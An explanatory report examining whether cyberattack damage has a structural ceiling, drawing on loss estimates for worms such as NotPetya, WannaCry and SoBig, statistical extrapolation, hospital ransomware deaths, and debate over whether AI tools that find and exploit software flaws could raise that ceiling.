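# The historical ceiling on cyberattack damage, and whether AI could raise it

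## What the claim of a ceiling says, and the terms it needs

A cyberattack is an attempt to use computers to disrupt, damage, spy on or steal from other computer systems. Governments use cyberattacks to spy and to put pressure on rivals, and criminals use them to make money. Since the 1990s, officials and experts have also warned of an attack that would black out a country or wreck its economy, but no such attack has happened. No cyberattack on record has killed people in large numbers or cost as much as the worst hurricanes and earthquakes, and most victims have had their systems back within hours, days or weeks.

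Some researchers conclude that cyberattack damage has a ceiling. Others think the world has been lucky, or that the conditions that have kept damage low are about to end because AI systems can now find software flaws and write the code to exploit them. Part of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from people using the same words for different things.

### How attacks work, in outline

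Most large organisations run two sorts of computers. Information technology (IT) handles data such as email, billing, payroll and patient records. Operational technology (OT) controls physical equipment such as pumps, circuit breakers, turbines and freezers. An attack on IT can wipe a hospital's appointment book, while one on OT can, at least in principle, break a machine, as the Stuxnet worm did to Iranian nuclear centrifuges. The two are connected, and a company that has lost its office computers may decide to stop its machinery too, as the American fuel carrier Colonial Pipeline did in 2021.

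Attackers get into computer systems using stolen passwords, deceptive emails, or flaws in software. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report by Halstead and Righetti (2026) for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), calls such a flaw a vulnerability and the code that takes advantage of it an exploit. Finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit are separate jobs that take different skills. Once the software's maker learns of a vulnerability, it normally issues a fix, called a patch, which users install after a further delay. A vulnerability is called a zero-day if attackers use it before the maker knows about it, when no patch exists yet.

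The payload of malicious software, or malware, is the part that carries out the attacker's purpose. In ransomware, the payload encrypts the victim's files, and the attacker demands money to unlock them. A worm is malware that spreads from machine to machine by itself, so the attacker does not have to break into each one. A worm can also carry a payload that encrypts files, or one that wipes them.

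### Three meanings of "ceiling"

The claim that cyberattack damage has a ceiling can mean three things. The weakest is that the largest harm so far was of a certain size, which is a recorded maximum. A stronger claim is that anything much larger is improbable. The strongest is that there is a structural limit, meaning that some feature of technology, institutions or motives keeps the harm from growing further.

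A car might never have gone faster than 120 kilometres an hour because its engine has a limiter that cuts in at that speed. Its owner might instead be a careful driver, in which case the limit disappears when she sells the car. Or she might have bought it last month and use it for shopping, with nothing limiting its speed at all. The log of past speeds would be the same in each case, so one has to look at the engine and find out about the owner to know what the car will do with a new driver.

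The two best-known destructive worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, both date from 2017, and Halstead and Righetti put their costs at roughly $1 billion and $10 billion respectively. But WannaCry contained an accidental "kill switch" that halted it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti estimate that with modest changes to the code, the worst versions of these attacks could have cost something like $100 billion. If they are right, the recorded maximum is well below any structural limit, at least for worms.

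A clean record is also weaker evidence of a low probability than it may seem. If the chance of a $100 billion attack had been 5% every year, independently, for 25 years, the probability of seeing none would be 0.95^25, or about 28%. So 25 years without such an attack is compatible with a yearly risk that most governments would find alarming.

Writers on the subject move between these meanings, sometimes within one article. *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes* (Johansmeyer, 2024) makes a structural claim in its title. Tom Johansmeyer, who used to run a service that estimates disaster losses for insurers, bases it on reversibility, meaning how easily people can undo the damage. Restoring software and data is quicker than replacing thousands of power poles, and this "appears to have created an upper limit" on the economic effect. Johansmeyer also argues from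 the record, objecting to a $3.5 trillion scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's of London partly because it would need one event more than ten times larger than all the cyber catastrophes of the past 25 years together. *Lights Out* (Johansmeyer, 2025) makes a claim about probability, that a cyber-induced outage affecting tens of millions of people is "highly improbable". All three claims may be true, but they need different evidence, and only the one about reversibility comes with a mechanism that somebody could check against a new kind of attacker.

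### The argument, step by step

Set out in full, the case for a ceiling runs like this:

1. No cyberattack so far has done harm beyond a certain size.
2. Identifiable causes explain why.
3. Those causes will persist.
4. Therefore future cyberattacks will stay within about the same size.

James Lewis put the claim bluntly in *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe*, a 2020 commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington. "There has never been a catastrophic cyberattack," he wrote. He argued that causing a catastrophe takes planning, reconnaissance and tools that most attackers do not have. An attacker would also have to hit either a few central targets, such as a power grid, or a great many scattered ones at the same moment, which is hard to organise. The states that could manage it fear massive retaliation. Lewis also argued that modern economies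 are tougher than they look, because people work around damage and repair it. He compared cyberattacks to the bombing campaigns of the Second World War, which planners expected to make civilian morale and production collapse. Instead, resistance hardened and production recovered.

Lewis offered less evidence on whether these causes will last. He pointed out that every year for over a decade, experts had wrongly predicted that criminals and terrorists would acquire high-end capabilities within two or three years. This is a fair reason to distrust the forecasters, but it does not show that the capabilities will stay out of reach. Lewis acknowledged that past performance may not predict the future.

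The dispute about AI concerns this third premise, that the causes will persist. Doubts about it predate current AI systems. In RAND's *Don't Buy the Cyberhype* (2013), Martin Libicki, another sceptic, asked whether levels of damage that were impossible at the time could become inevitable as everything came to depend on computers. He answered that all the trends were rising together, with both attackers and defenders becoming more sophisticated. This is a weaker claim than a fixed limit, because the balance could shift if one side improved faster than the other.

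Lewis returned to the question after the AI company Anthropic built Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In *The Myths of Mythos*, written for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Lewis argues that such tools mainly make existing attacks cheaper. The leading cyber powers have had similar abilities for years, and the best criminal groups already succeed so often that the additional losses should be marginal. Less skilled criminals and countries without dedicated hacking units will benefit most. Lewis expects a surge in crime that is expensive but not existential. Among the major powers, an "implicit political ceiling" still applies outside armed conflict, since none of them wants to set off a larger war.

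One protection on the 2020 list, the scarcity of skill, has weakened by Lewis's own account. Fear of retaliation still restrains governments with a lot to lose, but they are not the actors who gain most from the new tools. For the newcomers, the sceptical case has to rest on victims' resilience and on criminals' preference for profit over destruction.

The second premise is also less secure than it looks. If WannaCry stayed small partly because of an accidental kill switch, then luck was one of the causes, and nobody can count on luck to persist. Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* quotes John Halstead, who later co-wrote the worm report, as saying that the base rate of damage from cyberattacks "just doesn't seem all that big". In the same article, the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz objected that people have never used systems like today's AI in these ways, so there is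 no database of past cases for calculating a rate. Her objection has force against extrapolating from past damage totals, but less against arguments from causes such as the time it takes to rebuild an electrical transformer, which does not depend on who or what wrote the malicious code.

### Who expects worse, and how much worse

Many officials and AI developers reject the third premise. In the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (NSA, 2026), the heads of the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand agencies wrote that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date "in months, not years". They argue that AI lowers the barriers for attackers and shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use. OpenAI's open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, similarly describes a "limited window" in which to protect hospitals, water treatment plants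 and the infrastructure of the internet. Emerson Brooking, a security analyst quoted in Skinner's *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (2026), thinks a "cyber 9/11" is much closer than it was a few years ago because more actors can now find and exploit flaws, potentially against hundreds of targets at once. Even Lewis's old institute, CSIS, has published the opposite view to his, in Andrew Faulhaber's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, which describes power, banking, flights and phones all failing together and calls the scenario "unnervingly plausible".

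Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, said in Axios' *The Big One* that an attack on a scale not seen before is "assured", perhaps in one year, perhaps in five. *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the hedge fund Bridgewater invests on the assumption that an "economically destabilizing" attack has a one in three chance of happening within twelve months. If the chance had been one in three every year for the past 25 years, the probability of no such attack in that time would have been about 1 in 25,000. So anyone who accepts Bridgewater's figure and agrees that no such attack has happened yet has to think that conditions have changed very recently.

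These warnings mostly lack an estimate of how much damage to expect. "Economically destabilizing", for example, has no dollar figure attached. In the speech covered by ABC News' *British spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead* (2026), Blaise Metreweli, the head of the British intelligence service MI6, used "potentially catastrophic risks" to refer to attacks on infrastructure as well as chemical and biological weapons. The more than 50 leaders whom VandeHei and Allen interviewed expected constant and highly disruptive attacks over 18 months. Their best case was regular outages and small scares, such as losing access to a bank or to air travel for a day. Kevin Mandia, the founder of the security company Mandiant, told Axios that "the big one" would hit a few targets or one industry, because using the best weapons on everything makes no sense. A sceptic could agree with nearly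 all of this, because constant disruption and regular outages could occur without a single attack ten times worse than NotPetya.

### Measuring an attack

Whether a cyberattack has ever caused a catastrophe depends on the definition of catastrophe. Lewis requires mass effect with casualties and destruction, and finds no cases. Johansmeyer requires losses of at least $800 million, in 2023 dollars, spread over a significant number of companies, and finds 21 cases between 1998 and the time of writing. The survey of 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used an economic threshold of $20 billion a year, and one respondent said that cyberattacks already do more damage than that. Halstead and Righetti note that SB 53, a California law for AI developers, uses $1 billion, while OpenAI tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion in damage.

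The ceiling concerns damage from single attacks, where one release of a worm, or one coordinated operation against many targets, counts as one attack. Yearly totals are the wrong unit because they can rise without any one attack being unusually damaging. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* estimates that all cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A 20% rise in ordinary fraud and extortion would add $100 billion.

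In this report, a major attack is a single attack that causes at least $10 billion in economic damage, and a catastrophe is one that causes at least $100 billion or kills at least a thousand people. NotPetya caused about $10 billion in damage. Hurricane Ian caused about $100 billion in economic losses, by Johansmeyer's figures, and natural disasters reach that level fairly often. Matthew van der Merwe uses the same two dollar figures in GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* and judges $10 billion attacks on the grid "qualitatively easier" than $100 billion ones.

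Dollar losses don't capture all the harm an attack does, so it helps to also measure how many people it affects and for how long. A cyberattack in 2015 cut power to 230,000 people in Ukraine for up to six hours, which is at most about 57,500 person-days without electricity. Hurricane Ida left 1.1 million people in Louisiana without power for more than a week, which is more than 7.7 million person-days, over a hundred times as much. Deaths need a separate count, since an attack on hospitals could kill many people and cost comparatively little.

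For the economic part, one formula is enough:

loss = victims × loss per victim per day × days until restored × share not replaced by others + permanent damage

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack stops 10,000 firms for ten days, each firm loses $100,000 a day, and competitors pick up half of the lost business. The disruption costs $5 billion. Ruined equipment and unrecoverable data add $1 billion, for a total of $6 billion. If the attack instead stops 40,000 firms, they compete for the same technicians and spare parts (their shared restoration capacity), so recovery takes 30 days. Many competitors are down too, so 90% of the lost business goes unreplaced. The disruption now costs $108 billion, before any permanent damage, although no factor has grown more than fourfold. When many systems fail at once because they share a flaw, a supplier or a dependency, engineers call it a correlated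 failure. Correlated failure matters here because more victims can also mean slower repair and fewer substitutes.

Most of the factors usually used to explain the mild record limit one of these terms. Manual fallback, in which staff go back to paper or hand-operated valves, reduces the loss per day. Backups and repair crews reduce the number of days. Permanent damage stays small because machines are hard to break by computer. Attackers' restraint instead mostly affects whether anyone launches a large attack. If a government abandoned its restraint, only the other factors would limit the damage.

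## What the costliest cyberattacks cost

Finding the recorded maximum requires adding up what past attacks cost. Munich Re and Swiss Re, which insure other insurers, keep databases of hurricane and earthquake losses going back half a century, but nobody has kept such a record for cyberattacks. The nearest substitute is a list that Johansmeyer began informally in 2019 and has revised several times since. He draws mostly on estimates from news sites and corporate blogs, and his case for a ceiling depends on the list. Halstead and Righetti distrust most of its figures but still use it as their list of past worms.

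### Johansmeyer's list

Johansmeyer explains that he set the threshold at $800 million because the data are thin and a $1 billion threshold would have excluded two events. The 21 events in his first full count cost a total of $310.4 billion in 2023 dollars. Two email worms, SoBig (2003) and MyDoom (2004), made up more than 40% of that, at $65.2 billion and $66.6 billion. Events from 1998 to 2008 accounted for about 93% of the total.

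Johansmeyer then added four more recent events. Criminals stole data from many organisations through MOVEit, a file-transfer program. Others attacked Change Healthcare, which processes American medical payments, and CDK, which supplies software to car dealers. The fourth, the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, was a system error rather than an attack, but he counts it because its economic effects are comparable. His article *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* puts their combined cost at $5.7 billion, less than half that of NotPetya. The same article also gives totals of $8–10 billion and $810 billion for these four events. The $810 billion figure is clearly an error, and he probably meant $5.7 billion, since his later table gives $5.3 billion.

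That later table, from the journal article *Rewriting History* by Johansmeyer (2026), lists 24 events with a combined cost of about $356 billion in 2025 dollars. SoBig cost the most, at $73 billion, followed by MyDoom at $72.8 billion. NotPetya is tenth, at $13 billion.

Governments account for little of this. In *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes*, Johansmeyer puts their share at $40 billion over 26 years, which matches the combined cost of Yaha, WannaCry and NotPetya, the three attacks he analyses in *Small and Unthreatening* (2026). Yaha, a 2003 worm, accounts for more than half of the $40 billion, and he found only one estimate of its cost. Halstead and Righetti attribute Yaha to a group of Indian hackers retaliating against Pakistani hackers, and do not class it as a state attack. Without Yaha, the state total is about $18 billion.

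These sums are small next to the losses from natural disasters. No cyberattack on the list cost as much as Hurricane Ian. WannaCry and NotPetya together cost $16.7 billion in 2023 dollars, about a quarter of the $65 billion that Johansmeyer gives for Hurricane Ida. In 2005, the year of Katrina, Rita and Wilma, natural disasters cost $326.1 billion, roughly as much as all the large cyber events since 1998. From 1998 to 2021, natural disasters cost about $4.3 trillion, nearly 14 times the cyber total. Disaster figures also vary by source. For 2024, Johansmeyer uses $320 billion in *Rewriting History* and $635.8 billion in a set of slides from the same year. Even the lower figure is close to the total cyber losses over 27 years.

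### Estimates without methods

Johansmeyer writes that information on how anyone arrived at the published estimates is "virtually non-existent", and that many sites seem to have copied their numbers from one another. For the Chernobyl virus of 1998, his only source gives a range from $250 million to "Several Billion". He settles on $1 billion and calls the result "loosely ring-fenced guesswork".

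The figures for the largest entries are hardly better supported. Halstead and Righetti point out that speakers and sources at a single congressional hearing in November 2003 put the cost of SoBig anywhere from $500 million to $30 billion. Johansmeyer uses $37 billion, before adjusting for inflation. For the Melissa virus of 1999, one of his sources gives more than $1 billion. The man who released the virus agreed in a plea bargain that it had caused more than $80 million in damage, but Johansmeyer sets that figure aside as an outlier.

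Many of the very large early figures come from one computer security firm, Mi2g, which used a proprietary model that outsiders could not examine. Critics accused it of inflating its numbers to attract press and customers. As a rough check, Halstead and Righetti compared Mi2g's data with a survey of hundreds of American IT professionals, run with the FBI. Mi2g's data imply that the damage from significant attacks grew 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, while the survey found 1.6-fold growth. Applying the survey's growth rate to Johansmeyer's 1999 figure gives a cost for 2003 of $4 billion instead of $120 billion. The comparison is imperfect, because respondents calculated their losses in different ways and damage from a few spectacular worms could have grown faster than ordinary losses. Still, Halstead and Righetti say they would not be surprised if the estimates from before 2005 were too high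 by a factor of ten or more.

Johansmeyer relies on Mi2g as the expert source to settle several disputed cases. He even takes criticism of the firm as a sign of its credibility, which is hard to follow. His better argument is that if Mi2g's figures are exaggerated, the true losses are even smaller, and the gap between cyberattacks and hurricanes is wider than he claims.

That works for the size of the losses but not for their trend. Johansmeyer also argues that cyber losses have fallen steeply since the 2000s, perhaps because security has matured. In his table, losses average about $42 billion a year from 1998 to 2004 and about $3 billion a year over the next two decades. Dividing the early figures by ten lowers the first average to about $4 billion and removes most of the decline.

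His choices between rival estimates also make older attacks look larger relative to recent ones. For the old worms he usually takes the higher figure. For MOVEit he takes $1 billion, although published estimates run up to $15.8 billion, and for CrowdStrike he takes $1.7 billion rather than $5.4 billion. He rejects the high MOVEit figures because they come from multiplying the number of stolen records by a standard cost per record. For Wilton Re, a small reinsurer, that method gives a loss equal to nearly 80% of a year's life and health premiums, but the company announced no such loss. People in the insurance industry also told him that $1 billion was more realistic. The $15.8 billion estimate would rank MOVEit above NotPetya.

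The recorded maximum therefore depends heavily on which figures one accepts:

| Figures accepted | Costliest attack | Attacks of $10 billion or more |
|---|---|---|
| Johansmeyer's selected figures, in 2025 dollars | SoBig, $73 billion | 10 |
| The same, with events before 2005 cut to a tenth | StormWorm (2007), $17.5 billion | 3 |
| Halstead and Righetti's estimates, for the 2017 worms only | NotPetya, about $10 billion | 1 |

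Two RAND researchers calculated that NotPetya cost between $3 billion and $57 billion. Johansmeyer rejects the top figure as an extreme outlier, but if one accepts it, NotPetya rivals SoBig. None of these figures reaches $100 billion, so the world has not yet seen an economic catastrophe by any of them, though $73 billion, unlike $10 billion, comes close.

### NotPetya and WannaCry, worked through

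For NotPetya it is at least possible to check some arithmetic. The figure that most people quote, $10 billion, comes from Tom Bossert, who was the White House's homeland security adviser at the time of the attack. Bossert's calculation is not public. Halstead and Righetti searched the academic literature and found only one estimate with a published method, by Crosignani and colleagues (2023). They arrived at it as follows:

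1. They looked through American company filings, newspapers and a book about the attack for firms that NotPetya had hit directly. They left out firms in Ukraine and Russia, and also bodies such as government agencies and hospitals, for which they lacked financial data. Eight firms remained, including the drug maker Merck, the courier FedEx and the shipping line Maersk.
2. They added up what the eight had reported in lost or delayed revenue and in repair costs. This came to $1.8 billion.
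3. They identified 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the eight firms, and compared their results with those of unaffected firms of similar size in the same industry and country. Among the customers, earnings before interest and taxes fell by 1.3 percentage points relative to assets. Among the suppliers they found no significant effect.
4. They converted the customers' shortfall into dollars and got $7.3 billion, which they call conservative.

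The total is $9.1 billion in 2017 dollars, or about $12.4 billion today. Four-fifths of it is the customers' shortfall, which the researchers inferred from a statistical comparison; nobody reported it as a cost of NotPetya. (Halstead and Righetti call this part lost revenue in their main text and lost profit in their appendix, but profit fits the measure.) If only the $1.8 billion that companies reported were counted, NotPetya would still be on Johansmeyer's list, but far below the $10 billion threshold for a major attack.

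The estimate may be too high because one firm's lost sale is often another's gain. If Maersk cannot take a booking, a rival shipping line may carry the containers. The comparison in step 3 can count such a loss twice. If an affected customer loses $1 million of business to a competitor in the comparison group, the gap between the two grows by $2 million, although the economy as a whole has lost nothing. Some reported losses were only delays. Beiersdorf, a German consumer goods company, moved €35 million of sales from one quarter to the next.

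It may also be too low because it leaves out Ukraine, which had about 75% of the infections. Halstead and Righetti add the missing infections, adjust for Ukraine's lower incomes, and estimate the worldwide damage at about $17 billion.

Halstead and Righetti also made an estimate starting from Ukraine's losses. The country's finance minister said that NotPetya had cost 0.5% of GDP, or about $560 million, which is roughly $1,100 for each infected computer. Adjusting that per-computer figure for income in every other affected country gives a total of only $2.6 billion. They put less weight on this method, which is reasonable given that the head of Ukraine's cyber police described such figures at the time as "rather arbitrary calculations". They conclude that damage on the order of $10 billion is plausible.

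Dollar totals also understate the harm, because losing a thousand dollars hurts a Ukrainian shopkeeper more than it hurts Merck. Ukrainian incomes were between a tenth and a twentieth of those in the other affected countries, so Ukraine's losses look small in a world total. But one Ukrainian official said that about 5% of all the computers in the country were beyond repair after the attack.

The evidence for WannaCry's cost is weaker. Some sources put it at $4 billion and others at $8 billion, and both attribute their figure to the same risk-modelling firm, Cyence. Halstead and Righetti could not find the original estimate, so they made two of their own. For an upper bound, they multiplied NotPetya's cost per infected computer, about $17,000, by WannaCry's 230,000 infections, which gives $4 billion. This is an upper bound because WannaCry did less damage to each machine, and victims could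 sometimes recover their files.

Halstead and Righetti based the lower figure on a study that put the cost to English hospitals at about £6 million. They scaled that up to the whole health service and then to the world, and got around $1 billion. They are right to have little confidence in this result. A British government estimate put the cost to the health service at £92 million, which would imply $68 billion worldwide if the health service's share of the damage matched its share of the world economy. Halstead and Righetti give $1–4 billion as a credible range.

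### Losses, transfers and single victims

Rivals' gains are one reason a victim's losses differ from society's. The difference is largest in cases of theft.

On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.36 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in about 20 minutes, as Martin (2026) reports in *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds*. The company froze just under half of it. The FBI blames a North Korean group called TraderTraitor (The Irish Times, 2026, *Binance says 90% of losses from $6.3bn hack covered*). Binance set aside more than $6.34 billion of its own funds so that its users would lose nothing (Binance, 2026), and two weeks after the theft it announced that it had covered all the affected assets (The Korea Herald, 2026, *Binance says all asset losses from N. Korea-linked cyberattack covered*).

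This theft had a larger headline figure than WannaCry, but the stolen coins still exist. Security experts cited in CBS News' *How hard is it to recover the $6.3 billion hackers stole* called it the "largest bank robbery in human history", and a bank robbery also moves money without destroying it, which economists call a transfer. The loss to society is smaller and includes things such as the days when customers could not withdraw their money, the cost of the investigation and whatever exchanges now spend on extra security. North Korea's gain may also cause harm, depending on what its government buys, but the $6.3 billion does not measure that harm.

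Ordinary corporate losses often combine transfers of money with spending that uses up real resources. Surnow's *Who Pays?* breaks down what a data breach cost the credit agency Equifax: $221.5 million in the short term, $575–700 million in legal settlements and at least $1 billion in court-ordered security improvements. The settlements moved money from Equifax to other people, while the improvements used up real resources but gave Equifax better security.

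Johansmeyer's list also omits Equifax, because it was a single victim. It omits Jaguar Land Rover too, the British carmaker that had to stop production for about five weeks after an attack in 2025. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated that the attack cost the British economy about £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations. In *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?*, Johansmeyer (2026) classes Jaguar Land Rover as a big single loss, and argues that such cases don't necessarily have the same range of knock-on effects as attacks with many direct victims.

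The distinction is reasonable, but he does not apply it consistently. Change Healthcare and CDK were also single companies, and they are on the list because so many others could not work without them. When a carmaker stops buying parts, its suppliers cannot work either. His $1.6 billion figure for Change Healthcare is also the top of the range that its owner, UnitedHealth, expected to lose itself, so it leaves out the losses of the hospitals and pharmacies that made this a systemic event.

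Single-company losses are of limited use for estimating the ceiling, because very few companies are large enough to lose $100 billion. An attack that costs this much would need either many direct victims or one victim that a large part of the economy depends on.

### What 28 years can and cannot rule out

The list covers the 28 years from 1998 to 2025, and no attack on it cost $100 billion. How reassuring that is depends on the interpretation, and two simplified calculations illustrate the range.

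*Illustration 1: no catastrophe in 28 years.* As calculated earlier, 25 years could easily pass without a $100 billion attack even if the yearly chance were 5%. To find the highest yearly chance consistent with the record, let *p* be the yearly chance, and assume again that it is the same every year and that the years are independent. The probability of 28 years without such an attack is then (1 − *p*)^28, which is about 5% when *p* is 10%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, the record rules out only yearly chances above roughly 10%. A common shortcut, dividing three by the number of years, gives 11%. These figures are upper limits rather than estimates, and a yearly chance of zero would fit the record better.

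*Illustration 2: one attack of $10 billion in 28 years.* We can also use smaller attacks to estimate the chance of larger ones, if we assume how the two are related. Losses from many kinds of disaster roughly follow a power law, in which the chance of exceeding a given loss falls by a fixed factor each time the loss grows tenfold. An exponent sets that factor. An attack ten times as costly is ten times as rare with an exponent of 1, but only about four times as rare with an exponent of 0.6, because 10^0.6 is about 4. Distributions in which the chance of very large losses falls this slowly are called heavy-tailed.

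If NotPetya was the only $10 billion attack in 28 years, the yearly rate of such attacks is 1/28, or about 3.6%. An exponent of 1 then gives a yearly chance of about 0.4% for a $100 billion attack, or once in 280 years. An exponent of 0.6 gives about 0.9%, or once in 110 years.

Those estimates are imprecise because they rest on a single event. At 95% confidence, one $10 billion attack in 28 years is compatible with a true rate between about 0.1% and 20% a year. At the top of that range, the rate for a $100 billion attack would be 2% a year with the first exponent and 5% with the second. Because the power law has no upper end, the calculation also depends on there being no structural limit below $100 billion, which is the point in dispute. If repair and substitution stop losses from ever passing $50 billion, the true rate of $100 billion attacks is zero.

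Johansmeyer's figures include ten attacks that cost $10 billion or more, rather than one. A standard statistical fit to those ten losses gives an exponent of almost exactly 1 and a yearly rate of about 3.6% for a $100 billion attack, ten times the earlier rate. At that rate, the chance of going 28 years without one would still be more than one in three. Johansmeyer uses these figures to show how manageable cyberattacks are, but they imply a far higher risk of catastrophe than his critics' lower loss estimates do.

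Nine of the ten attacks happened in 2008 or earlier, so Johansmeyer could reply that the old rate no longer applies. He may be right, since a worm like SoBig would spread less easily today. But his evidence for a decline in losses is the contrast with the early 2000s, and the figures for those years are the least reliable on the list.

*The drivers of cyber risk* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2020) analysed more than 100,000 cyber events, most of them far too small for Johansmeyer's list. On average, deliberate attacks cost their victims less than accidents such as software bugs, but among the most expensive events, attacks cost more. The researchers' explanation is that defenders stop most attackers early, but one who gets through can do extensive damage. If so, the average attack is a poor guide to the worst one. Incidents that hit several firms at once also cost more. Costs rise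 more slowly than the victim's size, and a firm with 1% more revenue has costs only about 0.2% higher.

A research team used methods from disaster economics to calculate the losses from six widely discussed extreme scenarios. According to a team member's summary in the American Academy of Actuaries' *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*, the modelled losses were large but generally small enough to insure, although the uncertainty was significant.

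Aldasoro and colleagues also found a reason why past losses may understate how large extreme losses could be. Firms that rent computing from cloud providers such as Amazon or Microsoft have lower costs from cyber events, especially small ones. But as more firms come to depend on the same few providers, a failure at one of them can hit all its customers at once. The researchers expect this to make extreme losses more likely even as ordinary losses fall. They cite a 2018 estimate by Lloyd's that if one of the top three cloud providers went offline in the United States for three to six days, policyholders would lose between $6.9 billion and $14.7 billion. Even the low end is about four times the cost of the most expensive event on Johansmeyer's list since NotPetya.

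## How many deaths cyberattacks have caused

Deaths from cyberattacks are harder to count than financial losses because people disagree about what counts as causing a death. A death is direct if the attacker makes a machine injure someone. A traceable death is indirect. The attack delays or worsens a particular patient's care, and investigators can examine that patient's case. A statistical death shows up only as a higher death rate across many patients, and nobody can tell which of them would otherwise have lived.

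No publicly known cyberattack has directly caused a death, although Triton, malware that reached the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, could have. Attacks on medical devices could also kill. *Hospital cybersecurity risks and gaps* describes a recall of Medtronic insulin pumps whose settings a stranger could have changed wirelessly to give a patient a fatal dose. A single killing of this kind might be mistaken for illness or a faulty pump. But explosions and mass poisonings are investigated, so many direct deaths are unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

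Statistical deaths are much easier to miss. In the main American study of ransomware, the average hospital admitted about 64 patients a week under Medicare, the public insurance programme mostly for people over 65, and about two of them died there. If an attack raised the death rate by a third, it would add less than one death that week. Chance typically moves the weekly number by more than that. The hospital's staff could not see the effect, so a lack of reported deaths is weak evidence that there were none.

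### Deaths that investigators could examine

On the night of 11 September 2020, a ransomware attack prevented Düsseldorf University Hospital from treating a 78-year-old woman with an aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery. Her ambulance went instead to Wuppertal, 32 kilometres away. The diversion delayed her treatment by an hour, according to Fortune (2020), and she died soon afterwards. German prosecutors began investigating the hackers for negligent homicide, according to CCDCOE's *German hospital ransomware attack (2020)*, and the case became known worldwide as the first death from ransomware. The prosecutors later dropped the homicide case after concluding that the woman had been so ill that she would probably have died anyway.

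No court decided whether the ransomware attack on Springhill Medical Center in Alabama caused Nicko Silar's death, because the parties to her mother's lawsuit agreed to settle in April 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Nicko was born at the hospital on 17 July 2019, during the attack, with the umbilical cord around her neck. She suffered severe brain damage and died nine months later. The lawsuit, which Claims Journal (2021) describes, alleged that the failure of electronic devices had kept the doctor from monitoring the baby properly. Normally, the heart monitor readings also appeared on a large screen at the nurses' station. The obstetrician texted the nurse manager that she would have performed a caesarean section had she seen the readings, and wrote in another text, quoted in Schneier on Security's *A Death Due to Ransomware*, "This was preventable." These texts are strong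 evidence that the missing display mattered.

In June 2024 a Russian criminal group attacked Synnovis, which runs blood tests for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. The attack disrupted more than 10,000 appointments. A year later King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the attack. The BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* reported that the trust's review had found several contributing factors, including "a long wait for a blood test result". Claims Journal (2025) called it the first known case in which health officials had publicly confirmed that a cyberattack contributed to a death.

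The outcomes in Düsseldorf and London differed partly because the tests differed. A prosecutor has to show that the patient would have lived without the delay, while a hospital review can list the delay as one factor among several. The London death might not meet the prosecutor's test either.

Official figures can also rise long after an attack. Early reports on the Synnovis attack recorded no serious harm. Revised figures in 2025 included two cases of severe harm and more than 120 of low harm, among nearly 600 safety incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Patient Death Linked to NHS Cyber-Attack*.

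Other deaths may never enter an official count. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 published studies and searched health forums on Reddit. One of the studies describes a hacker who broke into Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy provider, and blackmailed patients with their therapy notes, which contributed to a suicide. On Reddit, hospital staff described patients dying while colleagues could not reach the doctors they needed. Another post described a baby who died after a monitor had tracked the mother's heartbeat instead of the baby's. Nobody has verified these anonymous accounts, and some may describe the same event. But some staff said managers had discouraged them from reporting problems, which would keep such deaths out of official figures.

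### Deaths visible only across many patients

The main evidence on statistical deaths is *Hacked to Pieces?*, a study that McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay first released in 2023. They compiled a list of 374 ransomware attacks on American health care providers from 2016 to 2021, 74 of which affected a total of 163 hospitals. They linked these attacks to Medicare's payment records, which show where patients were hospitalized and when any of them died.

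Hannah Neprash explained to Tradeoffs (2023) that a finding of no harm was possible because plenty of American medical care does nothing for patients' health, so losing some of it for a week might not matter.

The researchers compared patients who were already in hospital when an attack began with patients who were admitted in the previous five weeks and whose stays ended before the attack. They left out patients who arrived after the attack began because attacked hospitals turn some patients away, and those who still come may be more or less ill than usual. But patients still in hospital on any given date tend to be sicker, since people with minor complaints leave quickly. To correct for that, the researchers made the same comparison, using the same dates, at unattacked hospitals in the same state.

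In the appendix to the final version of their paper, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay compare patient deaths at attacked hospitals with those at comparison hospitals. At the comparison hospitals, patients still in hospital on the date of the attack were 2.77 percentage points more likely to die there than those whose stay had already ended. At the attacked hospitals, the gap was 3.95 points. The 1.18-point difference between these gaps is the apparent effect of the attack. Adjusting for age, chronic illness, intensive care and other characteristics raises it to 1.27 points.

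About 3.7% of the patients in the sample died in hospital, so this is an increase of roughly 34%. The increase is 1.40 percentage points, or 38%, when the comparison group is hospitals attacked later. From these results, Neprash and colleagues (2026) estimate that ransomware killed 69 to 76 Medicare patients in six years, about one a month.

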